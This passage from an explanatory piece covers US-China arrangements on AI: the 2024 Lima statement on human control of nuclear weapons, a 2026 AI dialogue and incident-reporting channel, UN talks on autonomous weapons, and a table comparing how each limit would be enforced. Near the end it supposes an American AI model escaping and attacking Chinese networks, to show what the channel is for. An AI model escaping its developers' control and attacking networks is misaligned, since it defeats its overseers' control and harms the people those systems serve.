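The agreements governments have actually reached are much more modest, and none forbids an attack on an AI programme. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political statement is not a treaty, and it does not prevent AI from advising the people who decide.

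In June 2026, a month after the Beijing summit, Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed AI during the eighth round of their trade talks. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that this was the first AI dialogue held within those talks.

Xi then visited Washington for a two-day summit. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that it ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before it began. On 25 September the White House said that the two countries had established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American statement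 uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's name for all AI, while the Chinese statement refers simply to AI, even though *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi had agreed on the new name.

Progress since then has been hard to follow. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the dialogue was under way. The two governments also plan to compare how they test advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). But as of 17 November the talks planned for that month had yet to take place, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had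 explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person's approval, involve many more countries. They began at the UN in Geneva in 2014. A group of government experts has been working on the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. The talks require consensus, so either could block a strict text.

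| Limit | Who would have to comply | How a breach would show | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | American and Chinese leaders and their nuclear commanders | Perhaps only through a leak or a launch | No agreed penalty |
| Incident channel | Both governments, and the companies that report to them | An incident becomes public and no warning came | Nothing agreed in public; each side would trust the other less |
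| Rules on autonomous weapons | The armed forces of states that accept them | Captured software, since the same drone may fly with or without a pilot | Criticism if the text is voluntary, possibly legal claims if it is binding |

Of the three, the incident channel could do the most to prevent a war over AI. If an American model escaped and began attacking Chinese networks, an early call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. Such a warning is fairly believable because governments dislike admitting that they have lost control of something. But a government could use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, and the channel is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart.
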